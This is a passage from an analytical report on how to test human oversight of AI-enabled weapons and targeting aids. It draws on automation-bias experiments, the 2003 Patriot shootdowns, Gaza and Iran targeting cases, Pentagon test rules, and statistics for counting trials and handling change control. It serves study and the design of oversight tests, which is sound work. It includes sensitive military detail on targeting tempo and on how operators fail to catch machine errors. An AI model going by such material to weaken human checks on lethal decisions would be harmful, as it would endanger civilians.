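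DVIDS reports that the operators came to trust the tools. One lieutenant arrived sceptical but said her trust grew when she found that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". That may be a good thing, since operators can also trust a tool too little. The War Zone describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for battle managers, the people supervising a tool need a harder test when it improves from 70% to 97%.

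In May 2026 the Air Force connected three AI tools in sequence to identify objects, match weapons to them and write the plans. A captain said his team could now do five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, though the Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors compound along such a chain, as they do across the five conditions of control. If failures are independent, three tools that are each right 97% of the time produce a correct final plan 91% of the time, and three that are each right 70% of the time do so only 34% of the time. An operator who sees only the final plan may struggle to tell which step went wrong. The most recent DASH experiment collected data on operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*,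 which is a step towards knowing how many taskings one person can check.

### What people do with bad advice

In an experiment, psychologists know when the machine is wrong, so they can measure how people respond to its errors, which DASH did not do. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments with 558 people. Each participant saw a series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian and shown for less than a second. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to decide which it was and whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion chosen at random.

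When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, which suggests that a warning in the operator's manual will have little effect. But the participants had only a faint memory to check the robot's opinion against. An operator who can look at a camera feed or an identification signal has a better reason to keep her decision, and might do so more often.

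*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task where they could check the advice they were given. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short familiarisation course could therefore do some harm if it gives operators confidence in the machine without teaching them when it fails.

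In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public. The summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar in both. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The public's rate was almost the same in both cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

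This is encouraging, but the cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they could do the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. If the cadets' skill was the main reason, training people to recognise aircraft would improve supervision more than general lessons about AI.

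The researchers randomised whether each recommendation was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets trusted it more because they had been told it had passed its tests. Officers ought to take test results seriously, but when they do, an out-of-date certificate can make their decisions worse.

None of these studies isolates the effect of speed, since everyone worked quickly. Two studies of civilians come closer. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty AI. Someone who follows bad advice half the time without a limit would then follow it about three-quarters of the time with one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on the analysis of tissue samples, also found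 that people relied significantly more on the AI under time pressure, and that this seemed to make the consequences of its errors worse. Yet time pressure hurt performance less when people had the AI's help than when they worked alone. An operator who has to decide quickly may well do better with a good AI than without one, even if time pressure makes her miss more of its mistakes.

In all these experiments, no lives were at stake, no superior officer was waiting for an answer, and the sessions were too short to tire the participants (the cadets took a median of 12 minutes and earned a small course bonus). Real stakes might make people more careful or more anxious to agree with the machine. The studies are good evidence that people in a hurry often accept wrong advice and that skill probably helps, but they can't be used to determine the error rate for a particular crew with a particular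 weapon.

Design can help too. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations help less reliably, because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. In the second DASH trial, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made the battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop. A tester would want to know whether they were also more confident when the reasons were wrong.

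### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men aboard. An American F-16 pilot also fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto him, but hurt nobody.

The first loss was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

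A minute is much longer than nine seconds, but the crew had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

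On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how people had less control over the system than they thought. The unit had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado incident. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. But the system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

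In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and counted nine engagements of real ballistic missiles, all successful. The system's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate could produce several false alarms. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine true ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screens would be wrong. The panel found the system's operation too automatic and recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

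John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, was less optimistic about just adding people. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that the Army automated the system and left its crews to monitor it, which people do badly over long periods. Crews trained mostly on routine drills, which do not prepare them to recognise unusual cases. In his view, a crew without real expertise adds so little that the system is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. This fits the West Point results, and it means that an army cannot fix poor supervision just by giving the crew a button to press.

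### Target lists in Gaza

How long Israeli officers spent on each target in Gaza is disputed. Kahn and colleagues report that Israel's military used two decision aids, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), in +972 Magazine, makes much more serious allegations, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

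The Israeli military denied this and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later press report, think that the claim about seconds was probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. No public record shows which account is right. If the officers' account is right, more time would not have helped much, because checking that somebody is a man cannot show whether he is a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was setting the required confidence level, which a test of the officers approving individual targets would not examine.

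### The Iran war and the school in Minab

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data to help plan operations, to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Preparing lists of proposed targets took staff hours in past conflicts, but Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, one Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets is the same, each one gets about a hundredth of the human attention.

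On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles mistakenly hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Outsiders know about the inquiry from unnamed officials who spoke to the press. They told the Los Angeles Times that the military's records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed walls separating it from the neighbouring base by 2017 and a playground by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

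According to these officials, the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Gupta recounts that a former senior defence official had earlier cautioned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven nominated the school, since the site had probably been on target lists for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* acknowledges that later reporting still does not settle whether Maven did so. Central Command's head has said that people make the final decisions.

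United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed in its duty to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The officials said that the order for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalise targets. This seems to have removed some of the last chances to catch the error. But the error was already years old, and an approver with an hour to spare might still have found only the wrong label if she had looked only in the main database. Staff cuts also seem to have removed chances to catch it. The Pentagon had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. The officials could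 not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. In the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, several targeting experts said they would like similar automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. Such checks could help a great deal with errors like the one in Minab. They would also give staff a better reason to expect the machine to find problems, so a test should include stale records that the new function misses.

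### Which pressures must a test reproduce?

The first consideration is time per decision, which should match the busiest period the crew is supposed to handle. An average is misleading because a staff that averages ten minutes per target over a whole day may have only one minute per target when the first wave of strikes is due.

Trials should set the number of simultaneous tasks as a separate condition. The team that completed five or six taskings instead of one may have checked each as carefully as before or less carefully, and a trial that counts only completed taskings cannot show which. Errors should also be about as rare in the test as they will be in service. An operator who finds a mistake in every third recommendation soon becomes suspicious, whereas one whose machine is right 97% of the time has good reason to be less vigilant. Reproducing this condition is expensive because rare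 errors need long trials. The next section explains how to seed them.

The studies described here contain hardly any evidence on fatigue. The DASH runs lasted 45 minutes to an hour, which is too short to predict how a crew performs in the eleventh hour of a night shift. The acceptance test will therefore have to include some trials late in a real shift.

Testers should also cut communications, and not only the link to the weapon. The problem in the Patriot case was that the crew could still fire after losing the wider air picture. In a realistic trial, testers would remove a source that operators normally use to check the machine, then observe whether the operators notice, slow down or carry on as before. For a decision aid, the equivalent trial would put a correction in a database the staff cannot reach.

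Pressure from command is the hardest condition to simulate, because everybody knows it is only a test. But an officer can still apply it by demanding a finished target list by a fixed hour, asking why the crew is behind, and questioning each refusal. The crew should also believe that refusing can have serious consequences, as it can in war, where an aircraft they decline to shoot at may be an attacker.

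## How should the test be built, and how many trials does it need?

The pass rule for the counter-drone crew requires operators to refuse 90% of the system's wrong labels. To check this, testers must show wrong labels to operators who do not know which labels are wrong, while reproducing the workload, fatigue and lost communications of a real shift. They must repeat this often enough that luck could not plausibly explain the result. In the calculations below, one trial is one wrong label shown to one crew, and the crew fails the trial if it lets the engagement go ahead.

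### Crews, tempo and the enemy

The army should pick the crews at random from the units that will receive the system, and give them the training those units will get. Volunteers will probably be people who already like the equipment, and a commander who is free to choose a crew will send her best one.

Testers can replay the timing of decisions from the logs of an exercise or a war, including the lulls and bursts. Peaks can be far above the average. In the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, there were 1,000 targets on the first day, roughly three times the campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day (13,000 over 38 days). After replaying the busiest hour, testers should keep adding targets until the crew starts to fail, to find the limit to write into the operating envelope.

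A team of people should play the enemy and be free to change tactics between runs. If they discover that the system treats anything slow as a light aircraft, they will fly their drones slowly. These changes make the statistics harder, since the tenth trial no longer repeats the first. One solution is to score only the runs in which the enemy's tactics were fixed beforehand, and to run free-play trials separately, investigating every wrong engagement in them.

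In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for a standard test rig that would automate some of this work. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports that the rig should attack the AI automatically and simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". Reproducibility matters because it lets testers cut the same link at the same second for every crew.

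The rig should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which helps test a claim of human control. Suppose the counter-drone system would fire at 20 friendly aircraft on its own and at 18 with an operator. Every shot needed her approval, but she prevented only two of the 20 mistakes.

### Making the errors

The best seeded errors are mistakes the machine itself made in developmental tests and exercises, because errors that a tester invents tend to be too obvious or too strange. The set should include friendly planes labelled hostile and attackers labelled friendly. For a decision aid, it should also include buildings whose use has changed since someone wrote the record. Some of the errors should carry high confidence scores, and they should appear at random intervals, late in the shift as well as early.

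The observers in the room should not know which labels are false, because their reactions could give the answer away. If the decision aid draws on live databases, the testers also need a reliable way to remove every false record afterwards. Otherwise, a fictional arms depot could later appear on a real target list.

### Choosing the conditions

Repeating one scenario 59 times would show only how the crew handles that scenario. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), written for government test teams, treats covering varied conditions as a separate problem from making each run realistic. It estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways.

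Testers cannot run every combination of conditions, so the guidebook recommends design of experiments, the branch of statistics for choosing a small number of informative runs. Ten factors with two settings each (such as day or dusk, clear link or jammed link) make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings at least once. This is an efficient way to look for faults that occur only when two conditions coincide. It can miss a fault that needs three, and the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 involved at least three. Testers should therefore add the combinations they already have reason to fear.

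An overall failure rate can also hide a condition in which the crew often fails. Suppose the test spreads its trials evenly over 16 conditions, and a crew fails 30% of the time in one of them (six drones, at dusk, under jamming, late in the shift) but never in the others. Its overall failure rate is under 2%, so a certificate for "less than 5%" would be accurate but would mislead a commander operating in that condition. Showing less than 5% in each condition separately would take 16 times as many trials. An option that needs fewer trials is to pick the two or three conditions in which a mistake is most likely or most harmful, give each its own pass rule, and leave untested conditions out of the operating envelope.

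Under the guidebook, the test also depends on the operator's role. When she must approve each action, testers should focus on whether the interface lets her make an informed decision. When she only supervises, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds effectively. For the counter-drone crew, testing supervision would mean including an engagement that starts correctly and goes wrong after launch.

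The method the guidebook calls experimentation is unsuitable for acceptance, because the criteria for success may change during the experiment. Testers use it to explore what a new system can do, which is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar drone, but the criteria for an acceptance test must be fixed before the buyer sees the results.

### Live and simulated runs

In a live run, real people use real equipment. In a virtual run, real people operate a simulated system, as in a flight simulator. In a constructive run, the people are simulated too, so a computer can complete thousands of runs overnight. Constructive runs can help testers find scenarios where the machine is likely to err. But they can't count as trials of human control, because the operator is software that behaves as its programmer expected.

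Most trials for the counter-drone crew will have to be virtual, since testers can't fly six attackers and a friendly plane over a range at dusk 200 times. The testers must then show that the simulation is good enough for this purpose. They run the same scenarios live and in the simulator and compare the results. According to the guidebook, they should compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

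Whether a crew passes can depend on how much its decision times vary, even when the average is the same. Suppose operators average 8 seconds per decision both live and in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds live and 1 second in the simulator. If the times follow a normal distribution and the limit is 12 seconds, operators will exceed it in about 16% of live decisions and almost never in the simulator.

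A fair comparison also needs a prediction written down in advance and live runs that the modellers did not use to tune the simulation. These runs are best done where the simulated result changes fastest. If simulated crews cope with five drones but fail at seven, the live runs should use six.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for simulation to be "rigorously and continuously" validated, using statistical comparison with physical tests. Validation has to continue because a simulation becomes outdated as the software and the threat change. The guidebook adds that testers should use government-owned simulations, to keep them separate from the developer's goals, and run the weapon's actual software in them where practical.

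The operator's behaviour is harder to validate than the radar picture because she knows that nobody can die in the simulator. If operators catch 27 of 30 seeded errors in live runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, so the live result would be consistent with almost any simulator. Testers can learn more from each run by comparing behaviour that occurs in every decision between the simulator and live runs, such as how long she takes and whether she looks at the identification signal.

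### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The guidebook is only advice, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set requirements for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since 9 December 2024. It divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Can the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To teach the model (testers may not use it to judge operational performance) | Yes |
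| Validation | To check how well the model is learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | To measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | To measure how the model copes with new and realistic conditions | No |

The independent set is needed because a developer who can see the test data will, deliberately or not, build a model that does well on that data. The set must contain no item from the other three sets, allow for erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data to show how the model performs when conditions change. The operational testers build the set and keep it from the developer with a "trusted agent", whom they and the programme manager appoint jointly.

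Two frames taken a second apart from the same video are different items, so they could fall into different sets without breaking the rule, and the model would in effect have seen the answer. Testers should keep all the images from one flight or one site in the same set. A withheld set also becomes less useful with use, because every score a developer receives reveals something about its content. The manual lists expanding the independent set over time as an optional part of testing, which should help if the additions are frequent enough. Testers should also add new seeded scenarios for crews and retire those that have become familiar.

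For the people who use the system, the manual requires testers to evaluate several things:

- how far users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope
- whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome
- how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds
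- whether the interface is usable and the instructions are adequate.

The requirement on unexpected behaviour comes closest to a seeded-error test. But the manual sets no number of trials and no pass mark, and its examples of test adequacy cover the variety of the data, not the number of crews. The manual defines workload as "how much work the system can handle", which could leave out how much the operator can handle. DOT&E includes operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and considers surveys "often the only means" of evaluating them. That seems too pessimistic about fatigue. If a crew catches 95% of seeded errors in its first hour and 80% in its eleventh, the testers have measured the effect of fatigue on control without a survey.

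### The gap for generative AI

The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", and the department promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error with rewards, and is a common way to teach software to fly or manoeuvre. Generative AI includes the language models that can summarise intelligence and rank targets. (The manual nevertheless requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as a fault of generated content.)

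The September guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. Such a tool would fall outside both documents. The general instruction on operational tests would still apply to it, but testers would have no settled procedure for the AI.

The exclusion probably still stands, but anyone planning a test should check. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manuals & Publications*, an undated list, records no change to the manual. Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes the department's rules, listed no change to it among those issued between 24 September and 10 December 2025. Later evidence is indirect. In March 2026, DOT&E announced that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals, and GAO recorded a related revision of test policy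 as planned but not done. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to 8 April 2026 and shows no newer instruction on operational tests, though it might not record an amendment to a manual.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a crew's true failure rate is p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a crew that bad to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for n:

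n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Testers need 29 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the counter-drone crew's pass rule for wrong labels. They need 59 for a rate below 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. The 95% confidence level means that a crew with a failure rate at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a crew which passes is good may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad crews take the test.

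A test that allows no failures is short, but many good crews would fail it. A crew that fails only 1% of the time has a 55% chance of passing the 59-trial test (0.99⁵⁹). Testers can make the test fairer by running more trials and allowing a few failures. The table shows this for a claimed failure rate below 5%. Its last column relates to clustering, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Failures allowed | Independent trials needed | Chance that a crew with a true rate of 1% passes | Trials needed at ten per crew |
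|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 166 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 261 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 348 |
| 4 | 181 | 96% | 507 |

Before testing begins, the buyer must choose a row and should also decide how many attempts a contractor may have. A system that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-trial test by luck. If the contractor may take the test five times, the chance of passing at least once rises to 22%. Retesting after a genuine repair is fair, provided the repair is recorded and the seeded errors are new.

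The formula assumes independent trials, but ten trials with one crew are not independent. If the sergeant misunderstands what a dashed symbol means, she will misread it all ten times. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the results of trials by the same crew. With m trials per crew, the number of trials must rise by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten trials per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the test needs 166 trials instead of 59, which requires 17 crews. The 0.2 is an assumption, and testers should estimate the real figure from a pilot study.

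Running more trials with the same few crews adds little information. If results from the same crew have a correlation of 0.2, one crew can never provide as much information as five independent trials, however many it runs. Sixty flawless trials from two crews provide about as much information as nine independent ones, which can rule out only failure rates above roughly 30%. So if a programme reports hundreds of successful engagements, a reader should ask how many different crews took part.

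### When the machine is rarely wrong

These calculations count errors shown to the crew, and a more accurate machine makes fewer errors, so testing the crew takes longer. War on the Rocks reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. At Maven's rate, testers would collect 59 natural errors from about 150 outputs, which would take a little over an hour at 30 seconds each. If the machine errs once in 100 outputs, collecting 59 natural errors would take 5,900 outputs and about 49 hours. With ten errors per crew, the 166 trials would take about 138 hours, and a claim of less than 1% failure would need 249 hours even without clustering.

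Seeding extra errors shortens the test, but operators who keep finding errors will look for more of them. With one error in ten outputs, the 59 trials take about five hours. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured a related effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers who searched cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in 100 did. Finding a tool in a picture is simpler than checking a machine's label, but if anything like this happens to a counter-drone crew, the crew could pass a 90% rule in a heavily seeded test and fail it in service.

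Using many crews avoids much of this. If 59 crews each work through 100 outputs at the natural error rate, each session lasts 50 minutes and contains one error on average. This also largely removes the clustering problem. The total is still 49 hours, but the army has to find and train 59 crews, and a 50-minute session cannot reproduce the boredom of a three-week wait.

Testers can reproduce the natural error rate, at least approximately, by hiding errors in a unit's ordinary exercises over a long run, so that no particular day feels like the test. A crew that handles 500 outputs in a week would meet about five errors. With five trials per crew, the clustering factor falls to 1.8, and 22 crews could complete the test in a week each. Testers could also run most crews at one error in ten outputs and a few at one in 100. The difference between the two groups' results would give a rough estimate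 of how much the more frequent errors inflate the crews' scores.

The September guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which each stage builds on earlier results. In the version the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers check the results after every trial and stop when the evidence is strong enough either way. Suppose they want to accept crews that fail 1% of trials and reject crews that fail 5%, with a 5% risk of error in each case. A fixed-length test needs 181 trials. In Wald's version, a crew with no failures passes after 72 trials, and each failure adds about 40 more. On average, the test takes about 110 trials for a crew that fails 1% of the time and 65 for one that fails 5%. The stopping rule must be fixed in advance, because a programme that can stop whenever its results look good has extra chances to pass.

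Bayesian statistics, which the guidebook also recommends, let testers count earlier evidence. Suppose crews in an earlier exercise caught 40 seeded errors without a miss, and the testers count each as half a trial because conditions were easier. They then need 38 new trials without a failure instead of 58. (The calculation starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, which gives 58 where the earlier formula gives 59.)

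Counting the old trials at half weight is a judgment, and the contractor will argue for counting them in full. DOT&E intends to draw on data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and early operational use, which could save a great deal of time in testing how well the radar works. In a test of human control, a contractor's trial with its own engineers at the console deserves little weight, and someone outside the programme should set that weight before the new results arrive.

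### Very rare events

The same methods can't support a claim that a wrong engagement will happen less than once in 100,000 decisions. Testing the whole system for that would take about 300,000 decisions without a single wrong engagement. The claim is easier to test in two parts. If the machine errs in fewer than 1% of outputs and the crew misses fewer than 0.1% of those errors, fewer than one output in 100,000 leads to a wrong engagement. To demonstrate that miss rate, the crew would have to catch 2,995 seeded errors without a miss. The seeded errors would also have to be as hard to spot as natural ones, which is doubtful because the haze that confuses the camera also hides the aircraft from the operator.

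Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this limit for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some flight software had to meet a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a single copy would take more than 100,000 years to run for that long. They also showed that if testers have no other evidence, a system that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. Similarly, if we again assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, a counter-drone crew that has just passed 59 trials without a failure has about a 50% chance of passing the next 59.

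Earlier experience can improve those odds, but only if the earlier systems and conditions were similar, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. For some claims, engineers can also use formal verification, a method described in the guidebook that gives a mathematical proof about every state a design can reach. It may be able to show that the software cannot launch without an approval signal, though it works poorly for very large systems and for interactions with the physical world. It cannot prove that the operator will withhold her approval when the label is wrong.

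## Which changes make an approved system a new one?

A crew that catches 59 seeded errors in a row has been tested with one version of the software, on one screen layout, against one set of enemy tactics. Engineers call the exact version that passed the test the baseline. Change control is the procedure for recording, assessing and testing every change to the baseline, then approving or refusing it. The procedure can detect a change only if somebody has recorded the baseline.

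### What belongs in the baseline

An ordinary program's behaviour depends mostly on its code. An AI system's behaviour also depends on its model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Two versions with identical code but different weights may label the same aircraft differently. The baseline should therefore include the weights file's digital fingerprint, which changes if anybody alters a single number in the file.

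New weights can weaken human control even when they make the model more accurate. Suppose a new model halves the counter-drone system's rate of wrong hostile labels from 2% to 1%, so that 1,000 labels contain 10 errors instead of 20. The remaining errors are harder to spot, such as friendly planes in haze, and operators catch only 70% of them, compared with 90% of the old model's errors. The crew now makes three wrong engagements instead of two, but a test of the model alone would show only an improvement.

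The training data belong in the baseline too, although the weapon does not carry them into the field. If a developer removes a few thousand pictures of light aircraft and retrains the model, testers can use the record to decide where to look for new errors. They can also use it to check whether images from the independent test set have leaked into training.

Settings can matter as much as the model. The counter-drone system labels an aircraft hostile when its confidence score passes a threshold. An officer who lowers the threshold to miss fewer attackers might raise the number of wrong labels in a deployment from 20 to 50. If operators still caught 90% of the wrong labels, the number of wrong engagements would rise from two to five. They would have to catch 96% to keep it at two.

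In a decision aid built on a language model, the prompt (the standing instruction the model receives with every request) is a setting of this kind. If someone changes it from "list possible targets and any signs of civilian use" to "list the 20 best targets", the staff may no longer see evidence that would have led them to reject a target.

A decision aid also depends on its databases, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. Freezing a target database would soon leave its records out of date, but the baseline can specify which databases the system uses, how old a record may be and who corrects it. Disconnecting one of those databases is then a change to the system.

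A change to the interface can change the result even if the model stays the same. Suppose a redesign moves the friendly identification signal from the main screen to a menu that takes three seconds to open. An operator facing six drones, who had 8.8 seconds for each, now has 5.8. A slower computer also reduces her time. If it takes 20 seconds to confirm a detection instead of 12, she has 7.5 seconds per drone instead of the original 8.8.

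The last two parts of the baseline are the operating envelope and the crew's procedures. Suppose the system wrongly labels one harmless aircraft in 100 as hostile. At a desert base where 2,000 harmless aircraft pass during a deployment, it makes 20 such mistakes. If the army moves it to a base near a civilian airport, where 10,000 pass, it makes 100. Operators who catch 90% of these mistakes would approve fire on ten harmless aircraft instead of two, even though the software is unchanged. Changes to procedures matter too. If the acceptance test checked that operators had the authority to refuse an engagement, a new order that they must call a superior before refusing takes that authority away.

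### The triggers in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive requires it to compare any modified autonomous weapon with the version that passed senior review. The comparison covers the system's algorithms, its intended missions, environments and targets, and the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use. If any of these "substantially differ" in a way that puts the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, it needs a new review before development and another before fielding.

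The scope of the approval therefore matters as much as the size of the change. Using a weapon against helicopters is plainly outside an approval for "small drones at fixed bases", but may need no new review if the officials approved it against "aerial threats". The directive's flow chart is slightly stricter than its text, because it applies an earlier approval to a weapon only if the weapon is "not substantially different" from the approved one. A programme with a broad approval would presumably prefer to rely on the text.

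The list also leaves out the interface, operator training and the size of the crew. This is odd, because the senior officials must verify before fielding that the interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgment. A programme could later hide the identification signal in a menu, or cut a two-week course to two days, without clearly triggering a new review. Counting a new screen layout as part of the "system algorithms" would stretch the phrase a good deal.

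Weapons exempt from senior review can change even more. In the counter-drone example, the system is semi-autonomous and exempt because the operator approves every engagement. Adding a mode in which it fires when she runs out of time would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It would still be exempt, because it defends a staffed base against sudden or massed attack, engages only equipment and lets her intervene.

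An exemption can also end without any change to the software. The directive requires commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. If a commander used the autonomous mode against the people launching the drones, the weapon would no longer engage only equipment, and the new use would need approval.

The directive requires testing in more cases than it requires review. After the initial operational test, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work, even for exempt weapons. The directive does not specify whether the operator's ability to catch an error counts as a critical safety feature. That ability should count if the owner relies on it to claim human control.

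One trigger for retesting is a change to the rules for moving between a system's operating states, such as "tracking", "awaiting approval" and "engaging". After such a change, the Pentagon's operational test office may require a new operational test of the whole system. This trigger would probably apply to the new firing mode, which lets the system go from "awaiting approval" to "engaging" by itself. It would be much less likely to apply to a new recognition model, which can label different aircraft hostile without changing any state or rule.

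The directive also requires monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests. The service that owns the weapon must provide for this monitoring together with the Pentagon's research and test offices. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that it covers changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon. It should catch the move to the civilian airport, provided that somebody has decided beforehand how much extra air traffic calls for more tests.

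### Who decides what is substantial?

The organisation that owns a weapon first decides whether it needs senior approval, because the directive makes the armed services and commands responsible for submitting weapons that do. A Pentagon working group can advise them, but the directive provides for this only at their request. An owner who relies on an exemption must document the reasons, but the directive sets no similar requirement for an owner who decides that a change is not substantial.

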